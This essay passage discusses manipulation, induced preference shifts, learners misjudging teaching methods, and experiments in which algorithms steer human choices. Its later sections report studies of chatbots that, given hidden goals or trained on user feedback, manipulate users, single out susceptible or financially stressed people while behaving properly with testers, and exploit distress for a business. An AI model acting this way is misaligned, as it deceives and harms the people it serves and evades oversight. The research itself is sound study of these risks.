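In his later work, Sunstein asks for more than a good result. *Manipulation* (2025) opens with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer themselves. Some may have had a nicer week and so been better off by their own judgement, but Facebook hadn't asked whether they wanted to take part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the book proposes a right against manipulation and applies it to artificial intelligence, deepfakes, nudges and social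 pressure. It also covers "sludge", the practice of deliberately making something harder than it needs to be so that fewer people do it.

A right leaves a decision to a particular person. A patient can waive her right not to be cut open by agreeing to surgery, but a surgeon can't waive it for her by citing his good results. Sunstein doesn't think the wrong of manipulation is absolute, and he allows that a doctor might be justified in manipulating a patient to protect her from a serious health risk.

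Sunstein mentions several reasons why people object when others overrule them for their own good. People may know best what fits their values. Even if they don't, they can learn from their mistakes, and they may be entitled to run their own lives anyway. Research on learning can test the first two, but the third would hold even if people were poor judges of what helps them.

### When the influence changes the judge

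A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that the system serving her has caused. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what such shifts do to the idea of serving people's preferences. They write R_θ(a) for the score a person would give an experience a while she is in the state of mind θ, which includes her moods and beliefs as well as her tastes. Since the software affects θ, one person can give the same week on a feed several different scores. Over n weeks, a designer could add them up in at least three ways:

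- Initial preferences: the person she was at the start scores every week, Σ R_θ₀(aₜ).
- Current preferences: she scores each week as she lives it, Σ R_θₜ(aₜ).
- Final preferences: the person she has become scores every week, Σ R_θₙ(aₜ).

Suppose Nadia spends four weeks on a feed full of political quarrels and, at another time, four weeks on a statistics course. The numbers below show how she would score a typical week of each, compared with a week without it, if someone asked her at that point.

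| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Course | 2 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 3 |

She dislikes the quarrels at first and then gets a taste for them. She begins the course keenly, hates most of it and is glad afterwards that she took it. The three standards give three different pairs of verdicts:

| Whose scores count | Feed | Course |
|---|---|---|
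| Initial | 4 × (−2) = −8 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Current | −2 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 3 | 2 − 2 − 3 − 1 = −4 |
| Final | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

A standard based on current preferences favours the feed and rejects the course. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to this standard, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which earns 10 a round. He scores the first theory at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at 100. Leaving him alone therefore scores higher over two rounds (20 to 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 to 30).

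Judging a system by people's final preferences is an even weaker safeguard, since the system can pass by changing people until they approve. Converting Bob becomes worthwhile after a single round, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues see a similar risk when companies train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, because this can reward flattery.

Judging a system by a person's initial preferences gives the verdicts on Nadia that most people would probably want. But a system that followed Bob's initial preferences would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he was one when it started, and would convert him back if he lost interest. Following initial preferences can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. An assistant that followed his original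 ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any formula based only on the scores will work. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch when an AI personal trainer prompts her to exercise. She resents the prompt, but once she has some energy she wants more prompts. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Likewise, a boy who dreads a reading course and comes to love it could produce the same scores as Nadia's feed, from −2 up to 3. A rule that uses only the scores has to treat the boy's course and Nadia's feed alike.

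A very cautious rule, which Carroll and colleagues call "unambiguous desirability", would allow a system only if every version of the person it could produce would prefer it to no system. This rule protects Bob, but it forbids Diana's trainer and both of Nadia's activities, since each gets a negative score from the person involved at some point. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either can reward unwanted influence or rules out too much.

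The standard could also be something other than the person's approval. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest keeping users within "safe shifts", such as the changes they would have gone through without the system. That limit is sensible for a feed but poor for a tutor, because people take courses to change in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

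### Preferences about being changed

The scores leave out whether the boy wanted to become a reader. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a person's preference about being influenced. Ashton and Franklin (2022) had already argued, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, that designers need this information to tell welcome changes in preference from manipulative ones.

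A meta-preference is a preference about a preference. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People also care how their preferences change. He might be happy to learn to like mushrooms by trying good recipes, but object if a supermarket paired them with pleasant music until he started buying them. Ashton and Franklin hold that manipulation changes people's preferences without their permission, and they don't think it has to be hidden.

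On this approach, someone would ask Nadia and the boy before they began how they would feel about changing. Although their scores match, Nadia might say that she would hate to become a person who enjoys political quarrels, while the boy might say that he'd love to be a reader like his sister.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that can predict when content will shift a user's preferences should ask the user's permission before serving it. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about what is in a film so that they can avoid reactions they don't want. A simpler proposal is to show users the preferences the system has inferred. If it has inferred that someone loves 1970s musicals, she can say she only watched one because her aunt was visiting.

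According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), companies have largely abandoned recommenders that use people's stated ratings, because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict clicks, but people click on guilty pleasures they would rather avoid. A system that learns only from clicks will miss that preference, which Ashton and Franklin want it to take into account.

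Meta-preferences can also change. Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences, though something like a chronic illness can alter them. They admit that a recommender could first influence a user's meta-preferences and then get her permission honestly. Klenk and Hancock's argument about autonomy raises the same worry, since someone could have shaped the standards she uses to endorse anything. Asking her early helps, because the feed has had less time to affect her answer. It would also help if somebody other than the company asked, and if the company kept the first answer so that Nadia could see in March what she had said in January.

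### Learners who misjudge good teaching

Another difficulty is that people can know exactly what they want to learn and still be wrong about which method is teaching it to them.

In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed 120 students six landscapes by each of 12 little-known painters, for three seconds per picture. For half of the painters, all six pictures came in a row (massed practice). The other painters' pictures were mixed together (interleaved). The students then tried to name the painters of new pictures. In the first round of the test, they got 61% right for the interleaved painters and 35% for the massed ones. Kornell and Bjork had expected the opposite, since seeing one painter's work in a row should make the style easier to spot.

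After the test, they asked the students which method had helped more. Interleaving had worked better for 78% of them, but 78% said massing was at least as good. In a second experiment, students only had to recognise whether a new picture was by a painter they had studied. Interleaving again worked better, but of the 72 students who thought one method was better, 64 picked massing. Mammarella, Fairfield and Di Domenico (2015) report in *Spacing as the friend of both memory and induction* that a later study by Kornell's group found interleaving also worked better for adults with an average age of 77.

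Kornell and Bjork's explanation is that students mistake the ease of massing for learning. A painter's second picture is easy to take in just after the first. *Metacognitive Management of Attention in Online Learning* concludes that teachers are subject to the same illusion and that both groups routinely choose the worse conditions.

This weakens the argument that people will learn from their own errors. The students in the first experiment saw after every answer whether they had been right, but this feedback didn't correct their opinion of massing. When Kornell and Bjork asked 28 of them which painters had been massed, the students did little better than chance on those painters. They had seen their mistakes but couldn't connect them to the method that caused them.

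Physics classes show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 149 students in two Harvard courses between two rooms. Students in one room tried problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions, while students in the other heard a polished lecture that worked through the same problems using the same handouts. The rooms swapped methods for the next class, which covered a different topic.

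At the end of each class, the students rated how much they had learned and then took a test written by someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials. After the active classes, they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower than after the lectures, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. A gain of that size would lift an average student above about two-thirds of the lecture group. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 said the active classes felt disjointed.

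Students don't always misjudge how much they have learned. In a similar trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more from the active sessions, possibly because they had years of experience judging their own learning. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* compares existing university classes and reports a fairly small gap. In classes with little group work, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it.

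Even so, a pupil's complaints or enjoyment during a lesson are weak evidence of whether the lesson is good. A tutoring company that tuned its software to student ratings could end up with smooth explanations that teach less. Supporters of reflective endorsement can accept this, because they mean approval by someone who understands how the method works, not approval in the moment. Neither group of students had heard how the method worked when they gave their opinions.

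That reply needs care, because any designer could use it as an excuse. A feed company could also tell unhappy users that they would approve if they understood. Explaining the method to people and asking whether they approve is much more reliable than guessing what they would say.

### Consent, explanation and an off switch

People can give consent before the difficult part begins. A student who signs up for a hard course has accepted some future annoyance, and her complaint in week three doesn't cancel her consent. But advance consent can trap people. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger.

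Her first instruction was a clearer sign of what she wanted in the long run, but she may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as better test results. A sensible arrangement would have let her decide at the start how she could back out, perhaps by repeating the request the next morning. This would stop a passing craving from overriding her first instruction without binding her for years to what she wanted in January. The arrangement works less well when she can't foresee what she is agreeing to, which was Parmer's worry about students whose teachers correct their reasoning.

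Explaining active learning to students seems to improve their opinion of it. Deslauriers and colleagues describe a physics course in which the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of term on the evidence for the method and on why it can feel like failure. At the end of term, over 65% of students said their opinion of its effectiveness had improved a lot, and 75% said the talk had made them view it more favourably. The course had no comparison group that missed the talk, so most of the students might have come to like the method anyway.

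An explanation can be a sales pitch. Deslauriers (2020), in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, advises teachers who use active learning to "sell it" to their students, and a company with a worse product could follow the same advice. Deslauriers also recommends an early exam to show students how much they have learned. This is a better safeguard because students can check the teacher's claim themselves. Similarly, a company that says its streaks help people learn Spanish could publish a comparison of learners who have streaks with learners who don't.

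A right to switch the method off protects people who never agreed to it or have changed their minds. But if Kornell and Bjork's students had had that right, most of them would presumably have switched interleaving off and learned less. To reduce that loss, a tutor could tell a student who wants to switch the method off how many fewer words she is likely to know by June, and then do as she asks. The switch also has to be easy to find and use. A company that hides it six menus deep, or deletes a user's history when she presses it, is using what Sunstein calls sludge.

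Software can teach learners to manage themselves instead of doing it for them. Psychologists call this a boost because, unlike a nudge, it builds a skill. Richter (2025), in *The ethical acceptability of personalization via intelligent systems in education*, favours tools that help learners set goals, set aside time and track their progress. But he also cites a review which found that the dashboards many courses provide give no information about which study tactics work.

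A flashcard app could more usefully have a student learn ten words by massed practice and ten by spaced practice, ask her which group she expects to remember, and show her both scores a week later. This would connect her errors to the method that caused them, which the painting test didn't do. She could then endorse the schedule because she had seen it work on her own memory. Boosts also have limits. Many people would rather leave the planning to the app, and a lesson on how feeds hold attention has to compete with a feed that changes every day.

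### Children

The learner's endorsement is the weakest guide for the people who get the most teaching. An eight-year-old can't say much about whether interleaved subtraction practice is a good idea, and she didn't choose to study subtraction. Deslauriers and colleagues found that students who knew less physics were worse at judging how much they had learned, and they expect students less prepared than theirs to misjudge even more. Their students were undergraduates, so applying this to young children is an extrapolation, but it would be surprising if children judged better.

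Richter discusses the "pedagogical paradox", the old puzzle of how a learner can become independent under someone else's guidance. He thinks much classroom technology avoids the puzzle by following B. F. Skinner, who thought good control could be hidden and leave pupils merely feeling free. A child's approval of such a system could be easy to win and would count for very little.

Parents and schools have to decide on a child's behalf, and they can reasonably consent to goals such as reading and arithmetic. It is hard to see how they could consent to a goal that serves only the company, such as getting her to open the app at weekends. The child still has some say. Even if she can't evaluate a teaching method, she can report that it frightens her or that she has stopped sleeping, and adults should act on that whatever her scores are.

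The learner's later gratitude is a final preference, and a system that shaped her for ten years may have produced it. This is a problem for the usual answer, that she will be grateful later, and for Godden's version of it, that interference should eventually leave people able to understand and endorse it. Her approval means more if the same education also equipped her to disapprove. A school could explain its tutoring software to pupils at 14, show them what it recorded and how it chose their exercises, and let them argue for changing it. If hardly any of them can find anything to criticise, the software may be excellent, or nobody may have taught them how to criticise it.

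### Who would approve of the three products

An adult who uses the flashcard tutor in Case A has accepted its goal, and the method is easy to explain. She may still complain, because words shown just as she is about to forget them feel harder than words she has just seen. The tutor can continue despite her complaints as long as she can stop whenever she likes. For a child, a parent or teacher has to accept the goal, and the company has to explain the method to them until the child is old enough to understand it.

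The feed in Case B aims to prolong use. Its users have not been asked to accept that goal, and few people would choose it for themselves. Many users might still approve of what the feed does for them, and researchers can ask them in surveys and trials. A user's approval after years of scrolling should count for less than what she would have said on the first day. The company could get better evidence by asking new users which interests they do and don't want to develop, and it could use their answers to limit what the ranking may do.

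Whether the streaks in Case C are acceptable depends on the user. Some people deliberately choose a streak because they know they'll be lazy in February, and they have agreed to the pressure they feel at ten to midnight. Others find that the app has started a streak without their agreement. The company could let everyone choose at the start and turn the streak off later without losing their progress. If it refuses because too many people would turn the streak off, it already has good reason to think that many users don't want it.

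## How far a model of learning can steer people without their noticing

People can refuse an influence only if they notice it, as they can when they turn off a streak. The view that manipulators exploit vulnerabilities is therefore most worrying if software can steer people both strongly and secretly. Critics doubt either that the influence is strong or that it is secret. On strength, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of nudges. After a correction for journals' preference for successful experiments, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. On secrecy, people often complain about advertisements that are plainly trying to manipulate them, so they can't be entirely unaware of the attempt. Experiments in which a program controls what people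 experience can test both doubts.

### Fifty rewards and two buttons

In 2019, Dan and Loewenstein announced the Choice Engineering Competition, which tests how far the timing of rewards alone can influence people's choices. A participant makes 100 choices between two buttons and tries to collect as many one-cent rewards as she can. Before each choice, a schedule assigns a reward to one button, both or neither, and she finds out only whether the button she pressed paid. The schedule must assign exactly 25 rewards to each button over the 100 choices. Contestants design schedules to get her to press one of the buttons, the target, as often as possible.

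A reward on the other button counts towards that button's 25 even if the participant never finds it. If a designer places all 25 at moments when the participant is 90% likely to press the target, she will find only two or three of them. Dan and Loewenstein compare the problem to planning a seminar with a different guest each week. An organiser who knows which lecturers are the most interesting has to spread them over the year so that students keep coming.

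The study compared two kinds of designer. A "choice architect" follows a rule of thumb such as primacy, and puts the target button's rewards at the beginning and the other button's at the end. A "choice engineer" uses a numerical learner model and searches among about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible reward schedules for the one that makes the model choose the target most often. In simulations with Q-learning, which uses the café rule, the engineer's schedule drew 64% of choices to the target, compared with 55% for the architect's. But a schedule tuned to the wrong learner model drew only 53%, so an engineer who misunderstands how people learn can do worse than an architect with a rule of thumb.

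The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) identifies the winning model as CATIE, short for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. Roughly, CATIE assumes that people judge an option by the rewards it gave after similar runs of outcomes, follow recent trends, tend to repeat their last choice, and sometimes explore. Its schedule beat those based on Q-learning or intuition.

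Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did even better without a numerical learner model. Their result doesn't conflict with CATIE's, because CATIE won among schedules fixed in advance, while their program reacts to each choice. They guessed that people like regular patterns, so the program first rewards every second press of the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, and later rewards presses more often again. If the participant tries the other button, the pattern stops until she commits to the target again. The program assigns the other button's rewards when she seems committed to the target, and leaves any that remain for the last few choices.

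The 262 people exposed to this program pressed the target button 69.8% of the time, more than twice as often as the other button. The effect was 1.16 standard deviations, nearly thirty times the average for nudges in the meta-analysis. This comparison makes the program look stronger than it is, because nudges usually have to compete with existing preferences, and people don't start out preferring one button. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that subtle influences never work.

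It is less clear how well hidden this influence was. Participants presumably had to notice the pattern, at least vaguely, for it to attract them. They didn't know that the other button had just as many rewards or that a program was timing the rewards. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report no measure of what participants noticed, and suggest that later experiments ask people to reproduce the pattern.

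The participants had good reason to favor the target. The averages imply that a typical person got about 19 rewards from 70 presses of the target and six or seven from 30 presses of the other button, so she would have been right to think that the target had produced rewards at a higher rate so far. Levy could fairly say she reasoned well from evidence that someone else had arranged.

She did lose by it, though not much. Participants earned about 25 rewards on average, the same as they would have got by pressing at random. Those who divided their presses fairly evenly earned 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest, a difference of about three cents.

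### Letting a program find the weak points

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues had to guess what would attract people, but Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a computer to find out. They first trained a neural network, the learner model, to predict people's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards, using data from 484 people who had done Dan and Loewenstein's task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the learner model towards a target. The adversary practised on the learner model because it needed far more practice than human volunteers could have given it. After this training, they tested the adversary on 157 new people, using the learner model to keep track of each person's choices.

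The adversary got people to choose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated learners. The results for this task now look like this:

| Schedule | Who made the choices | Share of choices for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first | Simulated Q-learners | 55% |
| Fixed, tuned to Q-learning | Simulated Q-learners | 64% |
| Adaptive, tuned to Q-learning | Simulated Q-learners | 70% |
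| Best fixed schedule in the competition | People | About 65% |
| Pattern of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues | People | 69.8% |
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues | People | 70% |

The 65% is an estimate from the margin by which Shani-Narkiss and colleagues beat the best fixed schedule.

In simulations, the adversary uses several tactics that nobody programmed individually. It often begins by rewarding the target button repeatedly. Once the person has settled on that button, it rewards her only now and then, which saves rewards for later and barely affects her choices. Meanwhile, it uses up the other button's rewards when she isn't pressing it. If she strays, it briefly rewards the target more often to bring her back. If she tends to return to the target after an unrewarded press of the other button, it places a reward on the other button just after she has left it.

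The adversary also needed the right model of the learner. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary trained on Q-learning against their model of humans, that model chose the target only 58% of the time. A company would need data on how real people respond, which feeds and tutors collect constantly.

Their other two tasks involve different behaviour. In one, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape but hold back for a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The adversary decided when the rare shapes appeared, without seeing how anyone responded. It spread them out but put more of them towards the end, when people are more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This effect is small, about two extra mistakes in 350 trials, but the adversary could change only the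 order of the shapes.

The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor got 20 units and could send some to a trustee. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to play the trustee and earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then repaid much less, and kept everything in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

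Another adversary was trained on the same learner model to make the two players' earnings equal. For example, if an investor starts with 20 units and sends 10, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves each of them with 20. This adversary reduced the gap in earnings. Like the greedy trustee, it made generous early repayments to encourage people to invest.

### Looking for steering in the logs

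If steering changes how people respond to rewards, it might leave traces that an auditor could find. In *Attractor Inversion* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to look for them. They fit a neural network with only four internal units to a person's choices, then work out where her preference would settle if the same event kept happening, for instance if she kept pressing one button and getting nothing.

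For that event, the settling point was −0.24 under ordinary schedules and +1.11 under an adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of pressing the button again, the chances were 44% and 75%. The steered people had learned to keep going through a run of failures, but their response to getting a reward did not change significantly. This fits the adversary's schedule, which gave rewards only occasionally and so taught people that a reward may follow several failures.

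George and colleagues suggest that auditors fit such a network to each user's log and flag anyone whose settling point drifts outside the normal range. Their two tasks match the button and space-bar tasks of Dezfouli and colleagues, and they replace the same general kind of neural network, so they have probably reanalysed the same data. Their reported results come from these laboratory tasks, where researchers know who has met an adversary and can compare them with people who haven't.

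A feed may have steered every user since the day they joined, so an auditor would have no normal range of behavior to compare them against. A group of users with a chronological feed could provide one. Even then, flagging someone outside that range would show only that they had learned to persist because of rewards. People can learn this without being manipulated, as when someone fishes in a lake where one cast in twenty gets a bite. The auditor would still have to find out who arranged the rewards and why.

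George and colleagues also say that they can predict who is susceptible before any steering begins. The correlation between people's starting point and their susceptibility was −0.60, which leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Some of that correlation could be a product of the measure itself if they defined susceptibility as a person's shift from their starting point, because someone who starts high has less room to rise. Even if people's end points were unrelated to their starting points, a graph of shift against starting point would have a slope of −1, and the slope they found was −0.86.

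If the prediction holds up, an auditor could use it to protect people who are easily steered. But the company gets the logs first and could use the same prediction to choose whom to steer.

### What people notice

The button experiments measured what people did but not what they knew. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, looked at both. An AI system helped each participant make 15 decisions, such as whether a person earned over $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The system gave a prediction and an explanation of how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had supposedly counted.

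Li and Yin trained a small model of how people combine the facts, an AI's prediction and the explanation for it when making a decision. They used the model to find explanations that would push people towards a chosen answer without changing the AI's prediction. In the adversarial version, they pushed people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners, or Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to. People's decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. In the benign version, they pushed people towards answers more likely to be correct, and accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks.

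Participants rated both versions of Li and Yin's altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the originals. Even the helpful version misrepresented the AI's reasons, much as a lying teacher uses a false data point to correct a cautious learner. If influence counts as manipulation because it is hidden, both versions are equally manipulative.

Similar ratings are only indirect evidence that nobody noticed the alterations, because each participant saw one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. A better test would be to show people a mix of real and altered explanations and ask them to pick out the altered ones.

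*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bears somewhat more directly on what people notice. Its 233 participants considered imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and rated them again. Some chatbots had instructions to help the user. Others had a hidden goal and earned 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular harmful option, but none if the user preferred the good one. All the chatbots had information about the user's personality traits.

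On the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the hidden-goal chatbot and 28% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) On the emotional problems, the figures were 42% and 13%. A third chatbot, which had the hidden goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, did no more harm than the one with only the goal.

Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they suspected a hidden motive, but some mentioned signs of one anyway:

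| Chatbot | Financial problems | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

These figures probably underestimate suspicion, since people can suspect something without mentioning it. But between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal found it helpful. The list of tactics seems to have made the chatbot's manipulation easier to notice on money questions without making the chatbot more harmful, so a company trying to steer its customers would have little reason to use crude tricks.

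### Whether disclosure helps

One remedy is to tell people about the influence. In Kroese's train station experiment, a sign explaining the healthy-food display didn't weaken the display's effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, labelling AI-written content has not proven effective at reducing manipulation either, and people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived as others.

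Notices like these give people little to act on. A reader who sees "AI-generated" still doesn't know which sentence to doubt. In the button task, a warning that "the timing of rewards may influence you" would probably not help either. But a participant told that "each button will give a reward exactly 25 times" would know that the button she has been neglecting is as good as her favourite, and might try it more often. Sabour and colleagues could compare a chatbot that says it has commercial goals with one that says it earns 100 points if the user picks the pre-order tracker. Comparing vague and specific notices in the same task would show whether disclosure fails in general or only when it is vague.

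If manipulation must be hidden, it would end once people read a specific notice, even if they still pressed the target 70% of the time.

### Chatbots that treat susceptible users differently

The chatbots in Sabour and colleagues' trial had instructions to steer people, but training can have a similar effect without them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get approving feedback from simulated users, some of whom were open to manipulation. The chatbots learned to identify these users and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

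A tester who tried such a chatbot as a typical user would find nothing wrong, and average satisfaction scores wouldn't reveal the problem either. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can reward, but not how often companies' chatbots behave this way. Training models to tell the truth is one proposed remedy, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can accidentally reward deception that is subtler and harder to detect.

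A later paper, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens when a business gives a chatbot a goal that customers can't see. In one example, an airline customer must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a hidden goal, the chatbot recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, the chatbot used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

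They tested 15 models on 540 such situations. They paired each message in which a customer revealed a difficulty with one that said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now," to check whether the chatbot was targeting the difficulty or pushing its goal on everyone. Fourteen of the models pushed the business's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. In the nine open-source models, the goal increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who said the opposite, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject fared slightly better than those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

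GPT-6.1-sol was the exception. It promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so a capable commercial model doesn't have to behave this way.

Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors that used only the conversation, as a consumer agency might. When a chatbot was pushing an option, the detectors could tell with 79% accuracy from its reply whether it was exploiting the customer's situation, though they did worse on kinds of vulnerability that weren't in their training data. It was harder to tell whether the business was behind the push. When the chatbot had instructions to hide the goal, detectors trained only on open goals did barely better than chance. Training them on several styles of instruction helped a lot. So an auditor may be able to show that a customer got exploitative advice before anyone can show who ordered it.

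*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed public policy, finance or health with the model, which was secretly arguing for one side, or read a similarly one-sided set of cards. They then had the chance to act on their views, in some tasks with real money. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how often it succeeded. The results also varied by subject and country. A regulator who wants to know whether manipulative replies harm airline customers would therefore have to measure what those customers do, as well as count the replies.

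### From one session to months of use

The 70% figure is not a good estimate of how far a feed can steer someone in a year. The two buttons were equally good, a cent was at stake, and participants had nothing else to choose. A feed competes with meals, sleep, friends and other apps, and its users already have their own tastes. Sabour and colleagues' participants were also deciding for imaginary customers, and people may be more careful with their own money.

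But feeds also have advantages that the laboratory programs lacked. The programs had to give 25 rewards to the option they were steering people away from, while a feed can leave out whatever its designers would rather people ignored. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did worse on people than on simulations, possibly because it pushed people into situations that weren't in the learner model's training data. A company can collect data from those situations and keep retraining its model. Steering people for longer may also help, since the bias that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues produced grew through most of the 100 choices.

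None of the button experiments tested whether people still preferred the target a week later. Pressing a button isn't the same as coming to want something, and some effects of order fade quickly. For example, people's preference for boxes with the valuable items at the start disappeared after a single night. To find out whether a feed changes its users' tastes, researchers would have to follow those users for months.

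People also have time to learn what a system is doing to them. The greedy trustee could safely keep everything in the tenth round, and did, because the game ended there. Most investors would presumably have been more careful in a second game. A company that wants its users to return has to steer them in ways they won't resent or won't discover.

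## Whether adaptive tutors leave learners more able

A company can also bring people back by giving them what they came for. Under most accounts of manipulation, the flashcard tutor seemed less objectionable because its student ends up knowing her words. But that prediction about her memory could be false. If the tutor times every card well and she still can't order a coffee in Madrid, it has used her forgetting to take up her time, much as a feed might. Its defenders need evidence that people can do more without the software after using it. Many experiments on tutors instead record what is easier to measure, such as whether students return the next day or how well they do with the software's help.

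### How a review schedule works

In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised sequences of nonsense syllables and found that he could match a day of cramming with half as many repetitions spread over three days. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, built a review schedule for the language app Duolingo on his forgetting curve:

p = 2^(−Δ/h)

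Here p is the chance that a student recalls a word, Δ is the time since she last reviewed it, and h is the half-life, the time it takes for that chance to fall to 50%. If h is four days, she has a 71% chance of recalling the word after two days, 50% after four and 25% after eight.

A review resets Δ to zero and usually lengthens h. Schedulers differ mainly in how they estimate the new h. In 1972, Sebastian Leitner proposed sorting flashcards into boxes, so that a right answer doubles the interval before the next review and a wrong one halves it. This makes h, in days, equal to 2 raised to the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. After a learner gets a word right three times, its half-life is eight days, and one mistake then cuts it to four. An older method, Paul Pimsleur's audio course, used fixed intervals that grew from five seconds to two years. An English speaker learning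 French therefore had to review *pantalon*, which she could guess from "pants", as often as *manteau*, the word for a coat.

To schedule a review just before a student forgets a word, a designer has to decide how often she should fail, even if the word's half-life is known. Solving the formula for time gives Δ = −h · log₂(p), where h is the half-life and p is the probability of recall. With a half-life of four days, a student who wants to succeed 90% of the time has to see the word again after about 15 hours, while one who accepts failing half the time can wait four days.

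Duolingo began with a version of Leitner's system. Settles and Meeder replaced it with half-life regression, which estimates how long it takes for a student's chance of recalling a word to fall to half. The estimate is based on how often she has seen the word, how often she got it right or wrong, and how hard the word is for everyone. They fitted the model to 12.9 million records of students practising words. Its predictions of recall were off by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for Leitner's system. Leitner's system did worse than predicting 86% for every word, which was off by 18 points.

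A scheduler also has to pick which words need practice, and the new model was no better at that than Leitner's system. Given one word a student had remembered and one she had forgotten, it ranked them correctly 53.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for Leitner's and 50% for chance. This is partly because students got most words right. One number per word may also be too crude. Pelánek notes that Czech pupils easily recognise "broccoli" but struggle to spell it, while they can spell "tomato" but often confuse it with "potato" in multiple-choice questions.

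Some newer schedulers use a forgetting curve that flattens out. FSRS, which the flashcard program Anki has included since 2023, describes each card by the number of days S until the chance of recall falls to 90%. In one version, the chance of recall after t days is (1 + 19t/81S)^(−1/2). After ten times S, this gives 55%, whereas an exponential curve that also reaches 90% at S days gives 35%. Anki also lets users choose their target success rate, and therefore how often they fail.

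### Remembering more and returning more

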